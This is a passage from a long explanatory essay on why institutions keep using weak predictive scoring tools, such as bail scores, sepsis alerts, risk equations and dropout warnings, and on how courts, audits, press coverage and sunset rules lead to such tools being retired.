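The simplest explanation is that institutions do not know their tools are failing. This fits Boston's thyroid reminder best, because the hospital repaired the fault as soon as it learned of it. It also explains why OxRec stayed in use from 2018 to 2025, except for the seven months between the inspectorate's warning and the pause. It cannot explain the heart disease equations, because Ridker and Cook had reported the overestimate to a federal institute a year before the guideline came out.

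Institutions can also choose not to find out whether their tools work. The Dutch probation service did not test its software properly, and Liu and colleagues report that Wisconsin's education department did not systematically collect data on what schools did with their dropout scores. An institution that never checks its tool cannot learn that it has failed, but this does not explain why the institution does not check.

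### Practices kept for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper, whether or not they work. An organisation with an approved procedure looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence. One of their examples is econometric analyses, which help to justify a company's plans to investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". The weather forecasts that Arrow's general needed "for planning purposes" are a similar case.

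Such procedures often conflict with the daily work, so the organisation keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, define goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Evaluation threatens such an organisation because it would document the mismatch. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and accrediting agencies also tend to avoid evaluation and accept credentials at face value.

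Kentucky fits the theory best, because judges there returned to their old habits while still receiving the scores that the law required. The theory also predicts less decoupling where customers can easily check the product. Lenders fit this prediction, since they can count defaults and do monitor their models.

Michigan and Dane County fit this theory less well. Michigan's sepsis alert and Dane County's bail score both stayed in use after researchers published tests of them, so their continued use did not depend on avoiding evaluation. Meyer and Rowan allow for organisations that treat evaluation as a ceremony, and Dane County's trial might be an example, because the county extended the scores to all defendants without waiting for the results. But a theory that can explain both refusing a trial and holding one is hard to refute.

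### Scores that ration and protect

Some tools stay in use because they serve a purpose other than forecasting. The clearest case is the domestic abuse form Dash, whose grade determines which victims' cases go to a multi-agency conference. Suicide risk labels seemed to protect staff from blame, and in Virginia a low score gave judges a justification for leniency towards sex offenders. The heart equations were used only to estimate risk so that doctors could decide on treatment, and any better estimate could have replaced theirs.

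In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) explains why institutions so often use numbers to protect themselves. Porter argues that strict rules of calculation are typical of distrusted professions, while secure professions can rely on their own judgement.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, but the Corps's methods could be very loose. Then electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, attacked the figures before Congress. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods and got a result that contradicted the Corps's for a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two agencies fought over it for more than a decade. The government responded by pushing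 for uniform methods, and the engineers lost much of their discretion.

If Porter is right, weak professions should rely on scores and strong ones should feel free to ignore them. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the scores less over time. Dutch probation officers, whose academy told them their judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. The comparison is rough, because the judges and the officers used different tools for different decisions. Cardiologists are an exception, since they have high standing but still adopted a calculator.

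Porter thinks rules have benefits beyond giving officials cover. He writes that tax officials free to set each person's bill might do better than the tax code, but their decisions would vary from place to place and people would suspect them of abusing their power. A published rule also gives opponents something to attack. The Dutch inspectorate could compare OxRec's code with its formula, which nobody could do with an officer's impression.

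### Rules, contracts and missing successors

A rule can prolong a tool's use, but withdrawing official support does not necessarily end it. Lenders could not drop Classic FICO while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required it, and the requirement continued after two replacements were approved in 2022. Suicide risk scales stayed in use despite 14 years of official advice against them.

The lack of a successor explains fairly well why the older heart risk equations stayed in use, since the guideline committees adopted PREVENT within two and a half years of its publication. It does not explain why many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model long after version 2 came out. Institutions can also stop using a tool without a successor, as the Dutch probation service did when it paused OxRec.

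Jess Phillips kept Dash for lack of a successor. The police already had DARA, but Britain had no form that charities and social workers could also use and that had evidence of forecasting better than Dash.

### Owners who judge their own tools

Before 2021, hospitals had little evidence of how accurate Epic's sepsis model was except the company's own figures. When Michigan's researchers found the model much less accurate than those figures indicated, Epic defended it, and had an obvious reason to do so because it sells the model.

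Ownership does not always have this effect. OpenAI soon withdrew its AI-writing detector, and the US Justice Department published the errors in PATTERN, though the law required it to. Owners' behavior may depend on what they stand to lose. OpenAI's business did not depend on the detector, whereas SafeLives owns Dash, sells training in it and got the job of examining the system around it.

### The "only support" defence

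Institutions often say that a score only supports a professional's decision. On that view, the professional is responsible for the outcome, and nobody has to answer for an error in the score. OxRec is the clearest example, because the Dutch ministry relied on this view when it said that nobody could trace the effect of the tool's errors. This explanation does not fit Classic FICO, which directly affects mortgage fees and is not presented as advice, yet has lasted longer than most of the tools.

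The defence can be tested by measuring how often a score changes decisions. In the Dane County trial, showing judges the bail recommendation changed about six decisions in 100. No such figure exists for OxRec. A score that changes almost no decisions does little good, but its errors also do little harm. If it changes many, someone has to be accountable for its effects.

### Escalation of commitment

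Psychologists call the tendency to keep investing in a failing project "escalation of commitment". Barry Staw popularized the idea with a 1976 experiment suggesting that people invest more in a failing choice if they made it themselves. Later tests have been less convincing. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which tracks attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one mixed result and one failure, in which 365 participants simply put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

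If the theory holds, a new manager should find it easier to drop a failing tool than the person who chose it. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, summarise experiments from 2024 in which people persisted most with goals they had set themselves and least with goals they had inherited. The heart equations fit this pattern, because someone who helped write the 2013 guideline led their defence. Phillips is a counterexample, because she inherited Dash and kept it even though she said that it did not work.

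Reputation may matter as much as personal commitment. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they added to an earlier investment than if they stopped. An official who retires a tool may therefore look worse than one who keeps it, even if retiring it is the right decision.

These experiments apply only partly to predictive tools, because they mostly concern putting more money into a project, whereas keeping a score usually costs an institution little. Managers can also make the opposite mistake and stop too early. In two experiments, Nickel and colleagues found that managers who had once abandoned a promising project feared repeating the mistake, and that those among them who focus on gains persisted more with the next failing project.

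### Wisconsin's dropout scores

A tool can look successful for years because it forecasts well. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Every year the system used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and race, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first.

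Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with their graduation outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The AUC was 0.80, higher than that of almost any bail or sentencing score.

The system underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, it predicted about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for others. A school that worked down the list would have reached white pupils before others at equal risk.

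To find out whether the labels helped anybody, the team compared pupils on either side of the cut-off, the method Stevenson and Doleac had used in Virginia. The system labelled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin of about 3 points was below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off were almost identical, but the department advised schools to prioritise the high-risk group.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
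|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, even though the team counted only districts that checked the scores at least once a year. That does not prove the system useless. A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about equal to the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method could also overstate the benefit to the state. If a counsellor has time for 20 pupils, the label may change only which 20 she sees. Graduation rates would then differ between pupils just below the cutoff, who gain help, and those just above it, who lose it, even if the total number of graduates stayed the same.

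Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They built one model with all the data and another with only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% of pupils the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the simpler model. If extra help raises pupils' chances of graduating by 5 percentage points, except for those already almost certain to graduate, helping 1,000 pupils from either group would produce 50 more graduates.

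The conclusion depends on that assumption. If help works best for the pupils in most trouble, individual scores are more useful than the calculation suggests. Targeting whole schools also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it allows remedies that individual scores cannot guide, such as smaller classes, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The team cautions against applying the finding to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City, because it depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are.

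In a federal trial of warning systems in 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year and the other measured outcomes did not change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. More than half of American public schools had adopted a warning system by 2015, before results from either trial were available.

The best explanation for why Wisconsin kept using its dropout-risk scores is that their failure went unseen. Teachers saw high-risk pupils drop out more often than others, as happens with any accurate score, whether or not it helps anyone. Schools did not have to use the scores, and about a third of districts did not log on in a typical year.

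### Which explanations fit which tools

In the table, "yes" means the evidence supports the explanation, "partly" means the explanation applies to some of the period or some of the users, and "no" means the evidence is against it. A dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Tool | Failure hard to see | Does another job | Rules or contracts | No successor | Owner judges it | "Only support" |
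|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart equations of 2013 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Suicide risk scales | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | – | – |
| Dash | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | – |
| OxRec | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dane County's bail score | No | – | – | – | No | Partly |
| Classic FICO | No | – | Yes | No | No | No |
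| Turnitin's AI detector | Yes | – | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Wisconsin's dropout scores | Yes | – | No | – | No | Partly |

The trial results for Dane County's bail score were public, but the county did not act on them. The most likely reason is that nobody made a decision, since the county's committee on bail reform could not meet. Nobody made a decision about Dash or OxRec either, because nobody was responsible for changing them.

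### Against predictive optimization

Some critics think the method itself is the problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, a hiring platform and a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

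They identify seven recurring flaws:

- A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A high bail set because of a prediction of reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters. Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' health costs, which are a poor guide to need when some people have less access to care.
- The training data may come from different people. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.
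- Some social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and adjusting the formula does not remove the underlying inequality.
- People need a way to contest decisions, which uses up the promised savings. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and they had no recourse.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the score. Under one proposal for allocating kidneys by expected years of life, patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger were likelier to get a transplant.

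Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue in the final version of their paper that the flaws make the approach "fail on its own terms". They want people to treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. *AI cannot predict the future*, the newsletter article that introduced the paper, lists 27 questions for campaigners and developers to ask about a tool.

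Wisconsin supports the first criticism but not the fourth, because dropout there was quite predictable. Several of the flaws also affect people who decide without a formula. A judge with no bail score still has to forecast an uncertain future, seldom learns the outcome and may treat groups differently. The main question is therefore who should bear the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues place it on the developer. Someone persuaded by Meehl's reviews would reply that removing a formula leaves the forecast to a person, and people have usually done no better.

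### When keeping a weak tool is rational

That reply is strongest when a tool has some demonstrated value and nobody has tested a better option. The heart equations met this standard for some years, since they forecast accurately for many typical statin candidates. Suicide scales did not, because clinicians' own estimates predicted repeated self-harm better. The Dash grades also fell short, since they were close to random.

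Suppose a tool sorts 60 of every 100 cases correctly, and its managers think their staff alone would sort either 55 or 65 correctly, with equal chance. The staff's expected result is also 60, so keeping the tool is reasonable, because switching would take money and effort without improving accuracy on average.

But a test would show whether the alternative is right 55 or 65 percent of the time. If the figure is 55, the institution keeps its current tool, which is right 60 percent of the time. If it is 65, the institution switches. Since the two figures are equally likely, average accuracy with a test is 62.5 percent. An institution with 10,000 cases a year would make 250 more correct decisions than without the test. The uncertainty that justifies keeping the tool therefore also justifies running the test, unless the test costs more than those decisions are worth.

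### Telling reason from inertia

The most direct way to show that keeping a tool is rational is to compare it with its alternative on the same cases. Researchers ran Epic's two sepsis models on the same patients, but only after the hospitals had switched models. The Dutch probation service never compared OxRec with its officers' unaided estimates, either while it used the tool or when it paused its use.

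Whether an institution makes easy repairs also helps show why it keeps a tool. If the reason is the cost of replacement, it should still fix whatever it can fix easily. That cost does not excuse OxRec's swapped formulas, which a few test cases would have exposed. The evidence from the heart equations is less clear, because re-estimating the baseline was easy but justifying a new treatment threshold was not.

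It would also help if institutions wrote down, before the results came in, what would make them stop using a tool. Dane County could have stated what fall in new offences or missed court dates would justify keeping its score. Keeping it may have been sensible even after the trial found no benefit, but the county left no decision that anyone could assess.

Institutions choosing their first tool have no old system to protect, so their choices help show whether inertia keeps tools in use. Inertia cannot explain why Multnomah County adopted the PSA after the disappointing results from Kentucky and Virginia, though the county had a practical reason: the PSA needs no interviews. For Epic's model, researchers could check which version hospitals chose if they first switched on a sepsis alert after 2022. If nearly all chose version 2, the merits of version 1 could not explain why other hospitals kept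 it, and the burden of switching would be the likelier reason. A hospital could then weigh that burden against the number of extra sepsis cases version 2 catches in a silent test on its own patients.

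## What gets tools retired

When Dane County's trial of its bail score ended, no rule required anyone to decide whether to keep the score. Institutions that have given up a tool have usually done so after someone, such as a court, an auditor or a journalist, forced them to decide. Some of these routes are much faster than others, and some lead only to a new version of the same tool.

### Two collections of cancelled systems

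In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They consulted experts and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They counted any software that helps or replaces human decisions, so their list includes facial recognition and programs that match benefit records as well as predictive tools.

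Of the 61 cases, 31 were systems that agencies ended after putting them into use. Agencies dropped nine others after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoria that the team classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. Most systems had more than one recorded reason for ending.

| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
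| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

"Legal action" includes ordinances passed by city councils, which account for nine of the 19 cases, so at most ten involved a lawsuit or formal complaint. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

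Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including chatbots and hiring software. In 24 cases the owner had abandoned the algorithm, and in the other 16 it was still in use. The team drew up a timeline for each case from public records and sorted the events into six phases:

- Discovery: outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm.
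- Diagnosis: they gather evidence, for example by testing its output.
- Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
- Dialogue: the owner answers, or refuses to.
- Decision: the owner or a higher authority repairs the algorithm, abandons it or changes nothing.
- Death: the owner moves to another method, and people may seek redress for past decisions.

Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Retirements forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent more than 2,000 hours and $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement. Oregon's child welfare agency had piloted a screening tool for four years but dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

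Johnson and colleagues also found that owners abandoned consumer products faster than tools that agencies use on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone products were easier to give up than tools that other procedures depended on.

Both teams found their cases largely through publicity, so their counts are limited evidence of whether press coverage helps get tools retired. For example, if journalists cover 40 of 200 weak tools, agencies might drop 20 of those 40 and, without announcing it, 20 of the other 160. A collection based on news reports would contain only the 20 retirements that had press coverage and miss the other half. To find out whether coverage helps, researchers would have to compare 20 out of 40 with 20 out of 160, but they cannot count the 160. The 16 surviving algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study only partly solve this problem, because critics had publicly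 attacked those too.

Many tools may be hidden from the public. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations were using or had used. Only 5% of them were in the public register. Many of the 433 were experiments, but an outsider could not have used the register to list the others.

### Canadian prison tests and the Supreme Court

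Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. In 2000, while serving a sentence in a federal prison, he read the manual of a reoffending scale and began a legal challenge to the tests that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used on prisoners like him. The case came to concern five tools, including some that forecast violent or sexual reoffending and one that was meant to measure psychopathy. One of the five was Static-99, an earlier version of the scale that the Dutch probation service uses for sexual offences.

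Developers had built five risk assessment tools used by the Correctional Service of Canada mostly with data from non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The scores could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and escorted leave, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. A trial judge temporarily barred the service from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2016.

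On 13 June 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by seven votes to two that the country's prison service had broken the law. The statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, but it had known for years of concerns that its predictive tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners and had not investigated. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that such tools are effective for them. Critics of predictive optimization want developers to bear a similar burden.

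The court's ruling meant that in practice the service had to review the tools or give them up, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018). The court did not find the tools inaccurate or order the service to stop using them, so a ruling of this kind can end with the tools passing review and staying in use.

The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) found that the scale, which staff use to help set a new prisoner's security level, still had predictive validity for Indigenous men. The Government of British Columbia reports that its corrections service evaluated its own risk tool separately for Indigenous people and found that it predicted reoffending well for them and for others. Neither evaluation covered the five tools in Ewert's lawsuit.

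### SyRI and the right to privacy

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system that combined personal data from several agencies to flag possible benefit or tax fraud for investigation. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued the state in 2018, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour in February 2020. The article *Predictive policing* reports that the government stopped using SyRI because the court had found a breach of the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

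The court ruled against SyRI partly because the government had kept its risk model and indicators secret, so neither the judges nor the people it flagged could check them. The same secrecy had protected the system from testing, and the court did not decide whether its forecasts were accurate. SyRI is often confused with the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Johnson and colleagues' description of the ruling seems to mix the two.

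The SyRI ruling came much faster than Ewert's. SyRI's opponents challenged the law that authorised it, so the court could end the whole system, while Ewert's victory depended on a duty to check. But a privacy ruling does not prevent the government from trying again with a better law. Campaigners soon nicknamed a new bill on data sharing between agencies "Super SyRI".

The case also increased demand for oversight of other algorithms. Staff of the Dutch audit office describe more intense debate in parliament and the press after the ruling (Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*). In 2021 the office wrote a framework for auditing algorithms, and one of the first systems it examined was a police system for forecasting crime.

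### Chicago's list and other outside evaluations

In 2013 Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List, a computer-generated list of people thought likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The first version that researchers evaluated had 426 names. Commanders were supposed to direct prevention work at these people but received little guidance on how. The department later scored almost 400,000 people on a scale up to 500.

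In a 2016 evaluation, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Although the list was meant to protect people, the researchers suggested that officers had used it to find suspects after a shooting rather than to prevent one.

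The department stopped using the list in November 2019, more than three years after that evaluation. In January 2020 the city's Office of Inspector General, which audits the police, published its concerns, including unreliable scores, scores based partly on arrests without a conviction, poorly trained officers, and weak control over who could see the data. The office also found that the department had no long-term plan to maintain the models. The evaluation made the list hard to defend, but its effect is difficult to separate from those of the auditors and the cost of upkeep.

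Outside evaluations worked better when agencies asked for them before committing to a tool. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to assess PRECOBS, a crime-forecasting system it was trying out, and then decided not to adopt it. Redden and colleagues cite this as good practice. Dane County also agreed to an independent trial, but it extended the score to every eligible defendant before the final results came in.

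### How the Dutch police dropped two forecasts

The Dutch police themselves decided to stop using two predictive tools, one within days of a news story and the other more than eight years after an evaluation.

Dutch police quickly retired RTI-G, a tool that scored people on their risk of violence. They had used it to choose people for a personal programme that could include more frequent arrests and searches and the confiscation of valuables. In August 2023 the investigative website Follow the Money reported that experts considered the tool ethically and statistically poor. The police stopped using it the same week, according to Dutch News' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023). They had planned to retest a validation from 2014, but decided against it because they doubted the tool's usefulness. They also promised a quality review of all their algorithms (NL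 Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023)).

The slow case was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast crime by place rather than by person. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, it divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted recent crimes of a given type in and around the square, as well as known suspects living nearby. A logistic regression turned these counts into a probability, and officers saw the riskiest squares and times on a map.

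Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (*Predictive policing*, 2017) evaluated CAS for the Police Academy. They compared burglaries in the areas of four pilot teams between September 2015 and February 2016 with the same months a year earlier. Monthly burglaries fell by about 5% to 9% in three areas and rose by about 9% in the fourth, while the national figure fell by about 14%. The evaluators stressed that such a comparison cannot prove an effect or its absence, but they found no sign that CAS had reduced burglary.

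The reason may be how officers used the maps. Some teams made no specific assignments from them, and most assignments were for extra patrols. In Hoorn, neighbourhood officers wrote assignments, but the officers in charge of a shift often did not pass them on. Most officers surveyed thought the pilot had not made them more effective, and only 13% said they would miss the information if it disappeared. Yet managers and staff wanted to continue, and the police extended the system to the rest of the country.

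The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported that the police did not check CAS for bias, and called the police response to its findings particularly worrying. The minister told parliament that students and doctoral researchers had already carried out more than ten studies of CAS in four years, and that the police had read them all and improved the system where necessary (Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications). The studies led at most to improvements, and CAS stayed in use.

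The decision to retire CAS came out of continuous legal, technical and ethical checks of police algorithms, including older ones, which the police began about a year after the RTI-G affair. CAS fell short of current standards, and the police concluded that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. The justice minister gave this account to parliament in van Weel (2026), *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*. He maintained that CAS had helped several teams, but admitted that its exact operational value was unclear.

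The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025 and recorded this in the register. The newspaper NRC reported it only in February 2026, under a headline that described the phase-out as quiet. Without the register and the newspaper, collections of cases would have missed this retirement, as they miss others.

In earlier evaluations, researchers asked how CAS could improve, whereas the new review assessed whether it met a standard and was worth the cost of repair.

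### Deadlines for American federal agencies

A sunset mechanism is a rule that ends a tool's use on a set date, or when a condition is met, unless somebody shows that the tool works. The US government has twice written rules close to this for its own agencies.

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum telling agencies to apply minimum practices to AI that affects people's rights or safety, or to stop using it by 1 December 2024. The practices included an impact assessment, tests under realistic conditions and continuing monitoring. In April 2025 the new administration replaced the memorandum with one that gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply a similar list to "high-impact" AI and required them to discontinue any such system that did not comply.

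Under both memoranda, an agency that does nothing has to stop using the tool. This reverses the usual default, which let Dane County keep its score without acting. But under either memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work, and the 2024 memorandum also allowed agencies to ask for an extension.

The definition of high-impact AI gives agencies a broader way to avoid the rule. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, so an agency can argue that a score is exempt because it only supports staff. The Dutch probation service might have argued this about OxRec. Neither memorandum sets a minimum accuracy, so a system with poor results can pass if the agency has tested and monitored it and judges those results acceptable.

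The effect of the deadlines is hard to measure. Agencies' published inventories of their AI systems can show that a system has gone out of use, but not why. An agency may have dropped a system in the month of the deadline because its contract expired or a newer product replaced it.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some predictive tools and imposes duties on the owners and users of others. Since February 2025 it has prohibited using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Van Weel told parliament that other systems for predicting offences or reoffending are classed as high-risk, which means they must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

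The provider of a high-risk system must collect data on its performance after sale, and must correct or withdraw the system if it breaks the rules. An organisation that uses the system must also monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. If this duty had applied to the Dutch probation service in July 2025, the service would have had much less freedom to keep OxRec running for seven months while it arranged an alternative.

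The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the date when most duties for high-risk systems would take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and credit.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a private lender a reason to leave an ageing model alone, since a significant redesign would bring it under the rules. The Act also covers only software, so a hospital could keep scoring patients with a paper checklist.

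### The cases side by side

The table gives the year of the first prominent public test, ruling or official warning for each tool. It leaves out software faults that engineers simply repaired. A dash means there is no clear evidence.

| Tool | Weakness shown | Retired or paused | What prompted it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart equations of 2013 | 2013 | 2026 | New guideline | PREVENT, with new thresholds |
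| Race term in kidney estimates | By 2020 | 2021 | Task force of two kidney organisations | Equation without race |
| Suicide risk scales, England | 2011 | Still widespread in 2025 | Official guidance | Formulation and safety planning |
| Dash, used by police | 2014 | From 2022, incomplete in 2025 | Police chiefs' decision | DARA |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 2021 | 2024 at Michigan; elsewhere still in use in 2025 | Outside tests and a new version | Version 2 |
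| OxRec | 2025 | Paused in 2026 | Inspectorate's report | Officers' own estimates |
| PATTERN, first versions | 2021 | 2022 | Yearly review required by law | Version 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 2016 | No general retirement | – | – |
| Dane County's bail score | 2024 | Not retired after the trial | – | – |
| Classic FICO | 2022, when newer scores were approved | Planned for 2028 | Act of Congress and regulator | FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 |
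| OpenAI's text detector | 2023 | 2023 | Company's decision | None |
| Turnitin's detector at ACU | 2023 | 2025, as a pilot | University's decision | Staff judgement |
| Wisconsin's dropout scores | 2023 | 2023 | – | – |
| Five Canadian prison tests | 2018 | No order to stop | Supreme Court ruling | – |
| SyRI | 2020 | 2020 | Court ruling | – |
| Chicago's list | 2016 | 2019 | Evaluation, audit and upkeep | – |
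| RTI-G | 2023 | 2023 | Press investigation | – |
| CAS | 2017 | 2025 | Police quality review | – |
| A-level grading algorithm | 2020 | 2020 | Public protest | Teachers' grades |

Publicity led to some of the fastest retirements. RTI-G was withdrawn within a week, and the A-level algorithm, which set British school-leavers' exam grades, lasted four days after the results came out. OxRec's owners had known about its errors for seven months, but paused it on the day the public found out. In each case, a single body could stop the tool at once, and staff already had an alternative. Doctors and hospitals could not drop the heart equations as quickly, because treatment thresholds depended on them.

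How quickly a tool is retired has little to do with the strength of the evidence against it. The police withdrew RTI-G without retesting it but kept CAS for more than eight years after a careful evaluation. Pressure that removes a bad tool in a week could remove a useful one as quickly. The institutions that moved fast also seldom tested what replaced the tool, as with OxRec.

Regular review tends to lead institutions to repair tools rather than retire them. PATTERN's yearly validation led to version 1.3, and the American bank guidance also favours repair. Outside criticism of Epic also led to repair, because the company wanted to keep selling a sepsis alert. A new version helps if the forecast is the problem, but not if better forecasts would change nothing, as seems possible in Dane County.

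CAS is the exception because a regular review ended it. The police had no product to sell, no law required the forecasts, and the reviewers weighed the cost of repair against the benefit. Other agencies could make the same comparison whenever they revalidate a tool.

Retirements lasted longest when an authority with power over every user withdrew permission for the tool or changed the software. SyRI lost its legal basis, and laboratories replaced the kidney equation for everybody who orders the test. Retirement took far longer when it depended on thousands of separate users following advice, as with the suicide scales and Dash. But a new law could bring SyRI back, and the Dutch probation service still intends to bring back OxRec.

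### The A-level grades and what stays behind

In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic closed British schools, and the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that most English school-leavers need for university. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then set the grades with an algorithm that relied mainly on each school's past results. At a school where hardly anybody had received the top grade, even an outstanding student was unlikely to get it. Small classes kept their teachers' estimates, because past results are a poor guide for a handful of students. This favoured private schools, which have more small classes.

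The results came out on 13 August, and almost 40% of grades in England were below teachers' estimates. Students protested, and on 17 August the regulator dropped the algorithm. Students received their teacher's estimate, or the algorithm's grade if it was higher. The exam boards also replaced algorithmic grades in other countries.

In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Upol Ehsan and colleagues studied the withdrawn algorithm's "imprint", their term for the effects that an algorithm continues to have after its owner removes it. They spent more than a year on the case and carried out 47 interviews in Bangladesh, where many students take British A-levels. The algorithm still affected the new grades, because teachers had produced their estimates and rankings for it and had expected somebody to standardise them. Universities had also started to allocate places using the withdrawn grades, so a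 student whose grade went up on 17 August might find that the place had gone.

Institutions that retire a tool rarely correct its past results, even imperfectly. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not reconsider the decisions their abandoned algorithms had influenced. The researchers knew of no employers that looked again at rejected applications and no child welfare agencies that reopened closed investigations. The Idaho settlement did restore people's original care budgets. Arkansas, where a similar algorithm had cut home care, paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. The American transplant network went much further when it corrected Black patients' waiting times.

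A predictive tool can stay on the market after one customer retires it. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-forecasting product, in 2020. The company later changed its name to Geolitica, and it still had contracts with dozens of other cities. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of its intellectual property.

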